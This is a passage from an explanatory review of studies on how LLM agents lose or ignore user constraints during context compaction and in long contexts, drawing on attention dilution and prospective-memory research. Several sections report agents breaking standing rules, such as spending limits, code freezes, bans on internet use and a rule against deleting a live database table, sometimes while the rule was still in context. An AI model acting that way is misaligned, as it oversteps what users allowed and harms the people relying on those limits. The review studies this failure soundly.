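The growth from 0.92 to 2.65 also comes partly from a change in which models supplied the data. At the lowest trigger that Salle and colleagues tested, the two GPT models compacted about 15 and 28 times per run, against about five for Claude Opus 4.6. The later points on the curve therefore come mostly from models that lose more rules, which makes the rise look steeper than it would be for any single model. This shift raises the average loss, so it cannot explain why the loss at the tenth compaction was lower than the simple calculation predicts.

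### How 17 per cent and 81 per cent can both be right

ProgramBench has no user who gives instructions during the task, so Salle and colleagues examined 44 real programming sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, each with at least one compaction. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied. The next summary preserved 81 per cent of them, which seems hard to reconcile with the 17 per cent that Wang and colleagues report.

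The two groups counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted only rules that limit how a task may be done, not the task itself. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints were feature requirements, which specify what the software should do, and summaries kept nearly all of those. But this difference explains only a small part of the gap, because the survival rate without feature requirements would still be about 74 per cent.

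The position of the rule probably matters more. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, the rule appeared once, at the start of a history of at least 100,000 tokens. When they moved it in the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36 per cent of the rules placed in the first message, 57 per cent of those in the middle and 80 per cent of those in the last message before compaction. Programmers give instructions throughout a session, so some of the constraints in SWE-chat must have been fairly recent.

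The summarisers also differed. The SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, while the 17 per cent figure includes methods that discard old messages without reading them. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, survival in the research histories ranged from 0 to 98 per cent depending only on the method.

Finally, the judges applied different standards. Wang and colleagues told theirs to count a rule as preserved only if the summary stated it as an instruction. Salle and colleagues also counted a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it. When Salle and colleagues repeated their analysis with a judge from another company, the share of lost constraints rose from 19 to 24.5 per cent.

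Wang and colleagues also tested 126 real constraints, which people had written in bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them, so the use of artificial rules in one study and real ones in the other doesn't fully explain the gap. The lower figures are thus a better guide for a rule that someone states once, at the start of a long job, to an agent with a weak summariser. The higher figure is for a mixture of old and new instructions in one commercial product.

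### What summaries leave out

In the SWE-chat sessions, summaries lost 6.2 per cent of feature requirements, but about six times that share of two other kinds of instruction. They lost 35.9 per cent of process instructions, which concern how the agent should work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 36.8 per cent of scope exclusions, which cover what the agent must leave alone. The second judge's results showed the same divide, but with the order of the latter two categories reversed.

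Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the rules only to continue correctly. An agent can't keep building a search page if the summary doesn't mention it, but it can do so without knowing that the user wanted the login code left alone. Files on disk add to the imbalance, because the agent may rediscover an omitted feature in the half-written program, while a prohibition usually leaves no trace in the code.

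A rule lost from a summary may be easy to overlook because task scores don't necessarily reveal the loss. Changing how often the harness compacted the history made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But those scores measure whether the program works, and an agent can break a rule while writing a program that passes every test. Training could reinforce the tendency to drop rules from summaries. *RECAP* points out that rewarding an agent for success at the whole task gives only indirect guidance about what a summary should contain. If the reward doesn't depend on following a rule, it doesn't favour summaries that keep the rule.

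The hypothesis fits the difference between features and exclusions, but it has not been tested directly, and usefulness is not the only thing that determines what survives. When Wang and colleagues moved the same rule closer to the end of the history, its survival rate more than doubled, although the rule was no more useful there. They attribute this to the shorter distance between the rule and the summarising prompt. To check this, they halved the length of the history. Survival rose from 36 to 59 per cent for a rule at the beginning, but only from 80 to 81 per cent for a rule at the end, which was already close to the prompt.

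The wording of a rule also had some effect. With Anthropic's prompt, putting "This is an important constraint:" before rules raised their survival rate in the tool-use histories from 9 to 22 per cent.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

A rule can disappear from an agent's context without leading to more violations. Chen's results show this most clearly for rules that a model would follow anyway. Five of the nine tasks involved company policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails only in English, and compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four involved general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Violations of these rose by only 6 percentage points, with no increase for two of the norms.

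This does not mean that summaries preserve safety norms better, because models often refuse such requests even without a rule. Their training has made them cautious, but it does not cover one company's spending limit or a temporary code freeze like Lemkin's. Violations did rise, by 14 points, on one of Chen's safety tasks, which asked the agent to delete a table from a live database.

Salle and colleagues looked for violations after compaction in the real programming sessions. When the summary had lost a constraint that applied to something the agent later did, the agent violated it in 7 of 24 cases (29 per cent). When the summary had kept the constraint, the agent violated it in 26 of 137 cases (19 per cent). A difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). But with only 24 cases, the true violation rate after a loss could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent, so the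 result doesn't show that losing a constraint is harmless.

The ProgramBench runs provided more cases, but violations were very rare. Agents broke a rule after 0.6 per cent of the cases where a summary had lost it and 0.3 per cent of those where a summary had kept it. Chance could again explain the difference. All the violations were of the ban on using the internet.

These weak effects are compatible with Chen's strong one because the two studies tested different conditions. Chen always followed the compaction with a request that required breaking the rule. In real sessions, half of the lost constraints never became relevant again, and even when one did, the agent often had no reason to violate it. Chen's experiment gives a better estimate of the risk of a violation when an agent needs the rule most, while the real sessions better show how often that happens.

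Agents sometimes break rules in long jobs before any context is lost. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the ProgramBench rules in 12 runs on the two main tasks. In 10 of them, it did so before the first compaction, while the user's original message was still in its context.

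## Why do models miss instructions that are still in their context?

Models often follow a rule near the top of the history less reliably after three hours than after three minutes, even though the harness resends the history with each request. As the history grows, the model has more text to process, the rule is further from the current step, and more of the other text resembles or contradicts it. Researchers have tried to separate these effects, mostly by testing whether models can find facts, which is easier to score than whether they follow rules. Neutral filler does surprisingly little harm to simple retrieval, but similar or conflicting text does a lot. The evidence on reasoning is less settled.

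### The middle of the context

By 2023 the context windows of some models had grown from about 2,000 tokens to as many as 100,000. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could use text anywhere in such a window. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer, and a search system had chosen the others for their relevance to the question. The researchers then changed only the position of the passage with the answer, so any change in accuracy had to come from that.

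The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages, or roughly 3,000 tokens.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's results form a U-shaped curve, like the one psychologists find when people recall a list. When given no passages, the model answered 56.1 per cent of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage.

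The curve is much flatter for Claude-1.3, whose best and worst positions differ by about four points. Claude-1.3 scored 76.1 per cent when it received only the right passage. Adding the other 19 passages lowered its score by at least 16 points wherever the right one was, so most of its loss came from the extra text.

With longer inputs, the start can lose its advantage. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. Models may therefore be more likely to miss a rule in a user's first message than the U-shaped curve suggests.

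### Where newer models still lose accuracy

In the usual test of long contexts, called needle in a haystack, the tester hides a sentence in a long document and asks the model a question that shares its wording. Recent models score almost perfectly, according to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), and this has encouraged the belief that long contexts are a solved problem. Chroma sells search technology for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they are not, but it published its code and the study is carefully designed.

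Chroma tested whether 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could answer a question using a "needle", a relevant sentence placed in a long text. It kept the question and the needle the same and added irrelevant text, testing eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the needle had less in common. Unlike in the 2023 results, the needle's position made no notable difference in this task.

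Chroma also asked models 306 questions about past conversations. Each model saw either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or an extract of about 300 tokens with the relevant parts. Every model did much better with the extract. The newer Claude models often declined to answer from the full history. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not provide the dates, although it did.

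NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes the wording shared by the question and the needle. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a needle that says "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and a question that asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to connect the opera house with the city. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small models at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7 to 17.2 per cent, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6 to 4.0 per cent. Larger models probably do better, and Chroma notes that nearly three quarters of NoLiMa's questions also need outside knowledge.

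A standing constraint often resembles the NoLiMa case more than the easy one. "Leave the customer records alone" shares no words with a command that drops a table called "accounts". The agent also isn't asked a question that would prompt it to look for a relevant rule.

Models also still struggle with tasks that need many facts at once. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on reproducing strings of digits and converting lists of 200 to 500 items. Every model became less accurate as the input grew, and they did especially badly on strings with many repeated parts. These inputs would fill a tiny fraction of a million-token window. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All of them were less accurate at the longer length, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Many also fabricated answers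 more often, with GLM 4.5 Air's rate rising from 3.4 to 12.4 per cent.

More reasoning only partly helps. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from their context, found that every model did worse with longer contexts. Higher reasoning effort often made little difference below 4,000 tokens and helped more at greater lengths. But *CL-bench* notes that longer texts are also harder to learn from, so its results cannot show how much of the decline comes from length itself.

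Long agent jobs are usually also hard ones, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of length from that of task difficulty. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), coding agents did worse on tasks that required more repairs building on one another. Those tasks also produced longer contexts, but the decline remained among runs of similar length.

Context rot may be mild in some real jobs. Salle and colleagues found that scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed steady whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But a later trigger also means fewer compactions, so the benefit of keeping more of the original text could have hidden any harm from reading a longer context. The experiment also covered at most 38 per cent of these models' million-token windows.

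### How attention spreads out

Attention lets a model use earlier text. For each token it processes, the model scores every available token, giving higher scores to better matches. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to take a weighted average of the information from those tokens. The weight of a token with score s is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all the available tokens.

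Because the weights add up to 1, each new token takes a share from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores Δ points above n − 1 irrelevant tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1).

If Δ is 8, then e^Δ is about 2,981. With 1,000 tokens in the context, the relevant token gets a weight of 2,981 / 3,980, or about 0.75. With 100,000 tokens, its weight falls to 2,981 / 102,980, or about 0.03, even though its score is the same. To restore the weight to 0.75, Δ would have to rise to about 12.6.

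The formula also shows why similar text interferes so much. If a token that scores as high as the relevant one replaces an irrelevant token in the 1,000-token context, the relevant token's weight drops from 0.75 to about 0.43. It would take nearly 3,000 extra irrelevant tokens to lower the weight that far.

Real models have many attention heads, which are separate copies of this operation with their own scores, arranged in many layers. One head might give most of its weight to an instruction while others spread theirs over the whole history. Training can also widen the gaps between scores. With a lead of 20 instead of 8, the relevant token would keep a weight above 0.99 even among a million others. Irrelevant tokens also differ in their scores, and later layers can amplify a weak signal, so a small weight does not necessarily lead to a failure. The example explains how dilution can happen,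 but it cannot predict when a particular model will miss a rule.

### Length against competing text

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026), who is not the Liu of the 2023 study, measured attention and accuracy together. Five small models each read a longer text containing a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and then had to complete the code. Liu kept the text's length and the sentence's position fixed and changed only the filler, which was either neutral (such as random words or one repeated sentence) or a series of similar statements about secret codes.

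Qwen2.5-1.5B was still at least 96 per cent accurate at 32,000 tokens with neutral filler, but 11 to 21 per cent accurate at 8,000 tokens and above with competing statements. Accuracy fell mainly because some of these statements gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97 to 100 per cent accurate without such a statement and 25 to 52 per cent accurate with at least one.

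This overstates the harm done by competing text. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another of exactly the same form gives it as 7306, even a careful human reader couldn't tell which is correct. At 32,000 tokens, the text contained about 50 rival codes on average.

Chroma's test of distractors is fairer because only one sentence correctly answered the question. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the distractors gave, for example, the best advice from a professor or the worst from a classmate. Even one distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew as the input got longer.

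Over 126,473 trials, Liu found that the attention left on the right sentence accounted for 35 to 58 per cent of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, depending on the model, while length accounted for 2 to 8 per cent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correct code lost almost no probability until the attention weight on the sentence fell to about 0.35, after which the model failed abruptly, as one would expect if a model can tolerate some dilution. But Liu did not change the attention weights experimentally, so the link is a correlation, and the largest of the five models had only 3 billion parameters.

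Long inputs may impair a model's reasoning more than its retrieval, so it can use a text badly even when it can repeat every word. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. In one test, they extended 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of them word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 per cent.

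Du and colleagues replaced the filler with blank space to remove distraction. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on a set of school mathematics problems and only 1 on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini gained 6 points on the mathematics, while Claude 3.5 lost 68 on the multiple-choice questions. The effect varies too much between models to attribute easily to length in general. Long runs of blank space are also unusual input, and Liu found that they hurt a small model far more than ordinary neutral text of the same length.

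Finally, Du and colleagues hid the filler from the model's attention but numbered the positions as if it were still there. Accuracy fell again, which seemed to show that distance alone does harm. Liu reproduced the drop on multiple-choice questions, then tried the same procedure on the secret codes. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell by 46 points when the filler was hidden but did not fall when the same filler was visible. Liu's explanation is that hidden filler creates a long gap in the numbering, which models never encounter in training. If so, this experiment measures the effect of the gap, and the case that length alone hurts reasoning is weaker.

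Chroma's results seem to conflict with Liu's, since accuracy in its tests fell with length even without distractors. The filler may explain the difference. Chroma used essays and scientific papers and often wrote its needles about subjects common in them, so a longer input contained more related material as well as more text. All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences than when it left them in a logical order, at the same length.

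An agent's history usually contains material related to its instructions. After three hours of repairs to a sales report, it might include hundreds of database commands, many of which legitimately changed a test copy. Each command is closely related to the rule about the live database, and some may look like evidence that changes are allowed. If the findings on retrieval carry over to rules, these commands should make the model more likely to miss the rule than the same number of tokens about something else would.

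### Why the start and the end can have an advantage

Attention by itself does not favour any position, so something else must account for the U-shaped curve. One proposed cause is the causal mask, which in most current language models lets each token draw only on tokens that came before it. The earliest tokens can therefore influence everything that follows, at every layer, while the latest tokens can influence very little. This gives early text more ways to affect the output.

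The evidence for this is indirect. *Lost in the Middle* includes a test of Flan-UL2, a model with a separate encoder that reads the input in both directions. On inputs no longer than those it was trained on, its scores for the best and worst positions differed by only 1.9 points. On longer inputs, it did worse when the relevant information was in the middle. Flan-UL2 was also trained differently from the other models, so the mask may not be the reason for the smaller gap.

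The mask does help explain another result from the same study. The researchers gave models a list of paired random codes and asked for the partner of one code. When the question came only after the list, the model had to process every pair without any information about which one it would need. With 300 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was 45.6 per cent when the relevant pair was in the worst position in the list. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent when the question appeared before and after the list. The same change made little difference with the Wikipedia passages.

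Position encodings favour recent text. Attention has no built-in information about word order, so a model needs a way to represent it. MPT-30B uses ALiBi, which lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the current token. Many other models use rotary encodings, which rotate the numbers representing each token by an angle that depends on its position. The score then depends on the distance between two tokens and tends to fall as that distance grows.

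*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* reports that adjusting the rotary encoding to suit the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa from 36.7 to 56.5 per cent at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2 to 29.1 per cent at 32,000. The encoding must therefore have been part of the problem, but it was not the only cause, because the score still fell by almost half between the two lengths even with the adjustment.

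A model may also miss text in the middle of its context because the important text in its training examples was usually at the start or the end. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this idea by training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about segments of about 128 tokens inside texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The resulting model was much better at using the middle. The way these models are built therefore doesn't make position effects inevitable, and better training might be why Chroma found so little effect of position in 2025.

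### Instruction drift in conversation

Following an instruction throughout a conversation is different from finding a fact in a document. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system message, talk to each other. One might be told to always reply in French and the other to sound very happy. In each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced one message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the instruction.

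Over 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system message. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed its instructions better, but its adherence still fell by about 10 per cent. The LLaMA chatbot also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Li and colleagues also ran a version in which the partner had no special instruction, which showed that imitation was not the whole explanation.

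Li and colleagues then measured how much attention the system message received, using one attention head in a smaller LLaMA model. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention had spread evenly over the growing text, the share would have shrunk with every token. They suggest that the model's own words stay close to its instructions in their internal representation, while the other party's words do not.

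To test whether the lost attention mattered, the researchers raised it artificially. They replaced π, the share of attention that goes to the system message, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With a k of 0.5, for example, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. The chatbot then followed its instructions better, which is stronger evidence than a correlation would be. But it also did worse on a test of general knowledge.

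These chatbots are now very old, and newer models vary a great deal in how well they keep following instructions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on a scripted debugging job. Each model read a file of eight formatting rules in the second turn and had to write a long incident report between turns 5 and 25. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 per cent of trials at turn 5 and in 33 per cent at turn 16, although it always obeyed a rule to include the incident number. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke any of the rules. The contexts reached only about 35,000 tokens, far less than most of these models can accept.

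Gamage also tried to separate the effect of length from that of content. Some trials added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, and others added 20 descriptions of similar length that were unrelated to cloud operations. The content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62 to 100 per cent of the extra failures. This agrees with the retrieval experiments, but the comparison covered only two models, and the cloud descriptions had raised their failure rates by only 13 and 7 percentage points. The comparison did not include Mistral Large 3, so the cause of its much larger decline is still unknown.

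Mistral Large 3 also broke the rule for reasons other than drift. It was already using bullet points in 27 per cent of trials at turn 5, only three turns after reading the ban. The final request was for a detailed, structured report, which a model would normally write with bullet points, so following the rule meant going against a strong tendency even when the ban was recent.

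## Can a model recite a rule and still fail to act on it?

Models can answer a direct question about something a user said earlier and still fail to act on it when nobody asks. In tests published in June 2026, GPT-4o recalled at least 98 per cent of such facts on request in conversations of 100,000 tokens, but acted on fewer than 40 per cent unprompted. Psychologists have found similar gaps in people who forget a postponed action or ignore a rule they can still state. It is less clear which rules models miss first. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about prohibitions, although their detailed results conflict less than their summaries do.

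### Remembering to act

People use prospective memory to remember their intentions and retrospective memory to recall earlier information on request. *Prospective Memory, Sleep, and Age* (2020) cites an estimate that failures of prospective memory make up 50 to 70 per cent of healthy adults' everyday memory problems.

Einstein and McDaniel (1990), in *Normal Aging and Prospective Memory*, developed a way to study these failures in the laboratory. As Maylor (2002) describes it, volunteers memorised lists of words after being told to press a key whenever a particular word appeared. Einstein and McDaniel expected older people to do much worse, because ageing mainly impairs the kind of remembering that people have to start for themselves. The older volunteers did worse on ordinary memory tests, but they remembered to press the key about as often as the young ones. Later studies have found age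 effects ranging from none to large, but the original result showed that recalling something and remembering to act on it are partly separate abilities.

The main difference between reciting a rule and acting on it is whether someone asks you to recall it. *Dual pathways to prospective remembering* (McDaniel, Umanath and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of having a message for a friend. When the friend appears, nobody tells you to search your memory, so you have to remember the message unaided while you are busy asking how she is.

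Psychologists disagree about how people manage this. In *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory*, Smith (2003) had volunteers decide whether strings of letters were real words. Some also had to press a special key if they saw any of six target words. This extra intention slowed their decisions considerably, and those who slowed down most remembered to press the key most often. Smith concluded that remembering to act requires some attention in advance, and so always takes some away from the main task. Cohen (2008) explains in *Number of cues influences the cost of remembering to remember* that, under this theory, people don't have to keep watch from the moment they form an intention.

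In McDaniel and Einstein's multiprocess account, people sometimes watch for the moment to act, but an intention can also come to mind by itself. This is likely when the main task already draws attention to the feature that identifies the target. Someone deciding whether "rake" is a real word has to process the word, so "press the key at *rake*" needs little watching. "Press the key at any word beginning with *r*" is harder, because the task gives no reason to notice first letters. McDaniel and colleagues describe an experiment in which the target appeared only once, after more than 500 of these decisions, when most people had stopped watching for it. People usually remembered to press the key when the target was a specific word, but seldom when it was a first letter.

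In another experiment, researchers told 82 people that they could ignore the extra task for now, then interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. None mentioned the extra task before a target appeared, but about 40 per cent did just after the first one. In *Prospective Memory and What Costs Do Not Reveal About Retrieval Processes*, Einstein and McDaniel argue that an overall slowdown like the one Smith measured cannot by itself show how people retrieve an intention.

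Spontaneous retrieval also takes some effort. *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control* (2025) cites work in which a moderately demanding second task left spontaneous retrieval intact, but a very demanding one, generating random numbers, disrupted it.

### Knowing a rule and ignoring it

In 1996 the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues described a failure they called goal neglect. *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample* (2016) defines it as being able to state a rule while making no attempt to follow it. In Duncan's task, according to *Binet’s Error*, people watched pairs of letters and digits flash past, reported only the letters on one side, and switched sides when a cue appeared. Many failed to follow these instructions, even though tests confirmed that they understood and remembered them. Duncan had designed the task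 for patients with frontal lobe damage, but healthy people showed the same failure.

Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, measured how often people neglect a rule they can still state. They taught 88 adults two tasks with five rules each and questioned them until they got every rule right. After 40 test trials in each task, the researchers asked about the rules again. They counted a rule as neglected if someone responded correctly on fewer than 25 per cent of the trials to which it applied. This happened in 28 per cent of cases. In 65 per cent of those, or about 18 per cent of all cases, the person could still state the rule correctly at the end.

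Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the 25 per cent threshold is arbitrary. People also had only about two seconds per trial, so some may have been too slow rather than neglectful. But Duncan's group had earlier found that people neglected a rule more often when the instructions contained more rules, even if they knew the others would not apply in the current block. Slowness on individual trials does not explain that very well. *Inattention and task switching performance* summarises Duncan's explanation that people turn instructions into a mental model of the task, whose parts compete for limited space, so a rule can lose influence over behaviour without being forgotten.

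### Asking a model and waiting for it to act

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of memory in language models. In one scenario, a user mentions that his cello is in the trunk of a taxi. The conversation moves on, and then the user writes "I've arrived." A model passes if it reminds him about the cello. To test recall, the researchers added a question such as "Where is the cello located?" to the same conversation.

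The benchmark contains 1,265 prospective tasks based on 488 scenarios, along with 440 matching recall questions. The scenarios include deadlines, unfinished tasks, and security checks that a programmer has temporarily switched off. Zhang and colleagues kept a scenario only if a leading model could solve it given only the original fact and the trigger. They also checked that the trigger alone did not produce the reminder, so a model could not pass by guessing.

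When GPT-4o saw only the fact and the trigger, it gave the right reminder more than 90 per cent of the time. This fell below 40 per cent as unrelated conversation extended the context to 100,000 tokens, while its recall stayed at 98 per cent or higher. If both figures cover the same scenarios, the model must have known the fact and failed to use it in at least

0.98 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.58

of them, or 58 per cent. A version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before it answers did only slightly better, falling from 96 to 44 per cent.

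However, besides prompting the model to search its context, the recall question names the cello, which "I've arrived" does not. The NoLiMa results suggest that shared wording makes text easier to find, so some of the gap may come from a better search cue rather than from whether the model was asked. A stricter recall test would ask "Is there anything I should keep in mind now?"

The scenarios suggest that shared wording matters a lot. In three of the five groups, more than 94 per cent of triggers shared no content words with the original fact. In the group that tests whether a user's plan breaks a rule the user set earlier, only 5 per cent shared none, and GPT-4o still acted correctly in about 90 per cent of these scenarios at 100,000 tokens. Similarly, people usually remember an intention when the main task draws attention to the right feature. The groups also differ in other ways, so shared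 wording may not be the only reason.

The result is reassuring for a rule such as "never run the billing script on a Friday" when the agent is about to run something called the billing script, but less so for a rule that shares no words with the command that would break it.

### Reminders that nobody needs

The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.2 set to high reasoning effort, lost much less than GPT-4o. The table compares it with three other models in short conversations, averaging about 2,500 tokens, and in 40,000-token ones. In the "competing request" tasks, the user adds an unrelated request to the message that should trigger the reminder. In the "no longer needed" tasks, the risk is already gone, for instance because the user has switched the security check back on, so the model should not mention it.

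| Correct responses (%), short → 40,000 tokens | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, competing request | Reminder no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 98 → 93 | 92 → 78 | 44 → 40 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 93 → 62 | 64 → 35 | 63 → 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 → 51 | 37 → 23 | 77 → 72 |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 69 → 38 | 36 → 19 | 70 → 83 |

GPT-5.2 gave a reminder in 56 per cent of the short conversations where it should have given none. A model that always gave a reminder would score 100 per cent in the first two columns and zero in the last, so part of GPT-5.2's success comes from its readiness to remind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a shallow rule of always reminding.

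That can't be the full explanation. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 gave needless reminders about as often as with it on (57 per cent), but caught fewer of the real risks (90 per cent with a simple trigger and 65 per cent with a competing request). Reasoning therefore helped it notice real risks without making it give more needless reminders. A growing reluctance to interrupt doesn't explain its worse results at 40,000 tokens either, because needless reminders became slightly more common there.

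The needless reminders may also be memory failures of a different kind. To stay silent, the model has to connect the trigger with both the original risk and the later message that removed it. If it finds only the risk, it will give a reminder that was right earlier in the conversation. Similarly, McDaniel and colleagues cite studies in which volunteers sometimes responded to a target after learning that the task was over. An agent would make a similar mistake if it kept observing a code freeze after the user had lifted it.

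### When nobody has asked for a reminder

In Einstein and McDaniel's experiments, the volunteers had agreed to press a key, whereas in most TriggerBench scenarios the user only mentions a fact and the model has to work out for itself that a reminder would be welcome. A model that stays silent might have missed the connection, or it might have treated the matter as the user's own business.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 by adding a general request to the original message, such as asking for a heads-up if the user forgot. In scenarios like the cello one, this raised the model's success in short conversations from 57 to 100 per cent, so much of the apparent forgetting disappeared once the user asked for help. At 40,000 tokens, the request raised success from 32 to 81 per cent. But when the user's last message also contained a competing request, the model still missed 59 per cent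 of the things it had been asked to watch for.

These last figures are the most relevant to standing constraints, because a user who says "don't touch the live database" has made an explicit request. But all the scenarios were chats in which the model had to speak up about something the user was doing. An agent about to delete a table has to stop itself, and its only cue is its own next command. TriggerBench did not test agents that use tools, so its percentages may not apply to them.

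Models also seem less likely to carry out an instruction when they have to do hard work between receiving it and reaching its trigger. Zhang and colleagues gave the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B a competition mathematics problem to solve in between. They used 30 problems, with 100 scenarios for each. The success rate fell from about 76 per cent after the problems that needed the least reasoning, around 3,000 tokens, to about 40 per cent after those that needed about 50,000.

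Zhang and colleagues also argue that difficulty matters separately from length. Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave the reminder in 47.1 per cent of the 272 cases where it had solved the problem and 37.8 per cent of the 143 where it had not. They call this gap statistically robust and take it as a sign that the model had less spare capacity after failing. However, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.07, and even that treats 415 attempts at a small number of problems as independent. The effect of length is much better supported than the idea of spare capacity.

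### Two studies, two rankings

Two studies disagree about which rules models are most likely to miss. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (March 2026), Mittal found that models almost always kept to prohibitions and most often missed things they had to do at the end of an answer. Gamage (April 2026) concluded that compliance with prohibitions decays while compliance with requirements holds. In both studies the rules stayed in the context, so compaction cannot explain the difference.

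Mittal tested three models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, on more than 8,000 prompts. Each of 90 basic prompts contained a task and a formatting rule, such as writing an essay in capital letters. Mittal then added more work to the same prompt, from a trivia question to five arithmetic problems or a news article to summarise, and a program checked whether the answer still obeyed the rule. Mittal reports that compliance fell by 2 to 21 per cent, while the full table of results shows drops of about 1 to 20 percentage points. Adding more work did not always reduce compliance further. DeepSeek followed the rules 78.5 per cent of the time with one arithmetic problem, 84.4 per cent with three and 72.2 per cent with five.

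With one arithmetic problem, compliance with a rule to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 percentage points in DeepSeek and by 17 in each of the other two models. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points in DeepSeek and did not fall in the other two. Compliance with bans on particular words never fell. Each kind of rule had only six basic prompts, so three of them could account for a 50-point drop.

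Mittal's explanation draws on the concept of prospective memory. A model can apply a ban on commas at every word it writes, but it has to remember an instruction to end with a certain phrase for hundreds of words before it can act on it.

Some of the failed answers suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the model may have applied the rule only to the original task. Mittal read all 187 cases in which a model completed the added task correctly but broke a rule it had followed in the original prompt. In 44 of them, the model wrote the required ending and then went on to the second task. One prompt asked for a rap about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and nothing after it, along with a summary of a news story. The model ended the rap correctly and then wrote the summary. A person might well have done the same, reasonably assuming that the rule applied only to the rap.

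In three other groups of failures, the model also followed the rule in one part of the answer and dropped it in the other, for example by avoiding commas in a rewritten sentence but using them in the arithmetic below it. These groups and the misplaced endings make up 169 of the 187 cases, and the model had clearly not lost the rule in any of the 169. It may have stopped applying the rule when the subject changed, or it may have read the rule as covering only the first task. Mittal's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. Most of the loss disappeared when Mittal put the rule under an emphatic heading and ended the prompt with a reminder. But that version also left out the original task, so the rule could no longer seem to apply only to the rap, and both explanations predict the improvement.

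Two of Mittal's other results resemble the human findings more closely. Models scored about 6 to 10 points lower on multiple-choice questions when they also had to follow a formatting rule, much as Smith's volunteers slowed down when they had a key to remember. The accuracy of o4-mini at arithmetic fell much further, from 93 to 27 per cent, but this result is unreliable. It compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule, and the model scored higher, at 54 per cent, on five problems with a rule.

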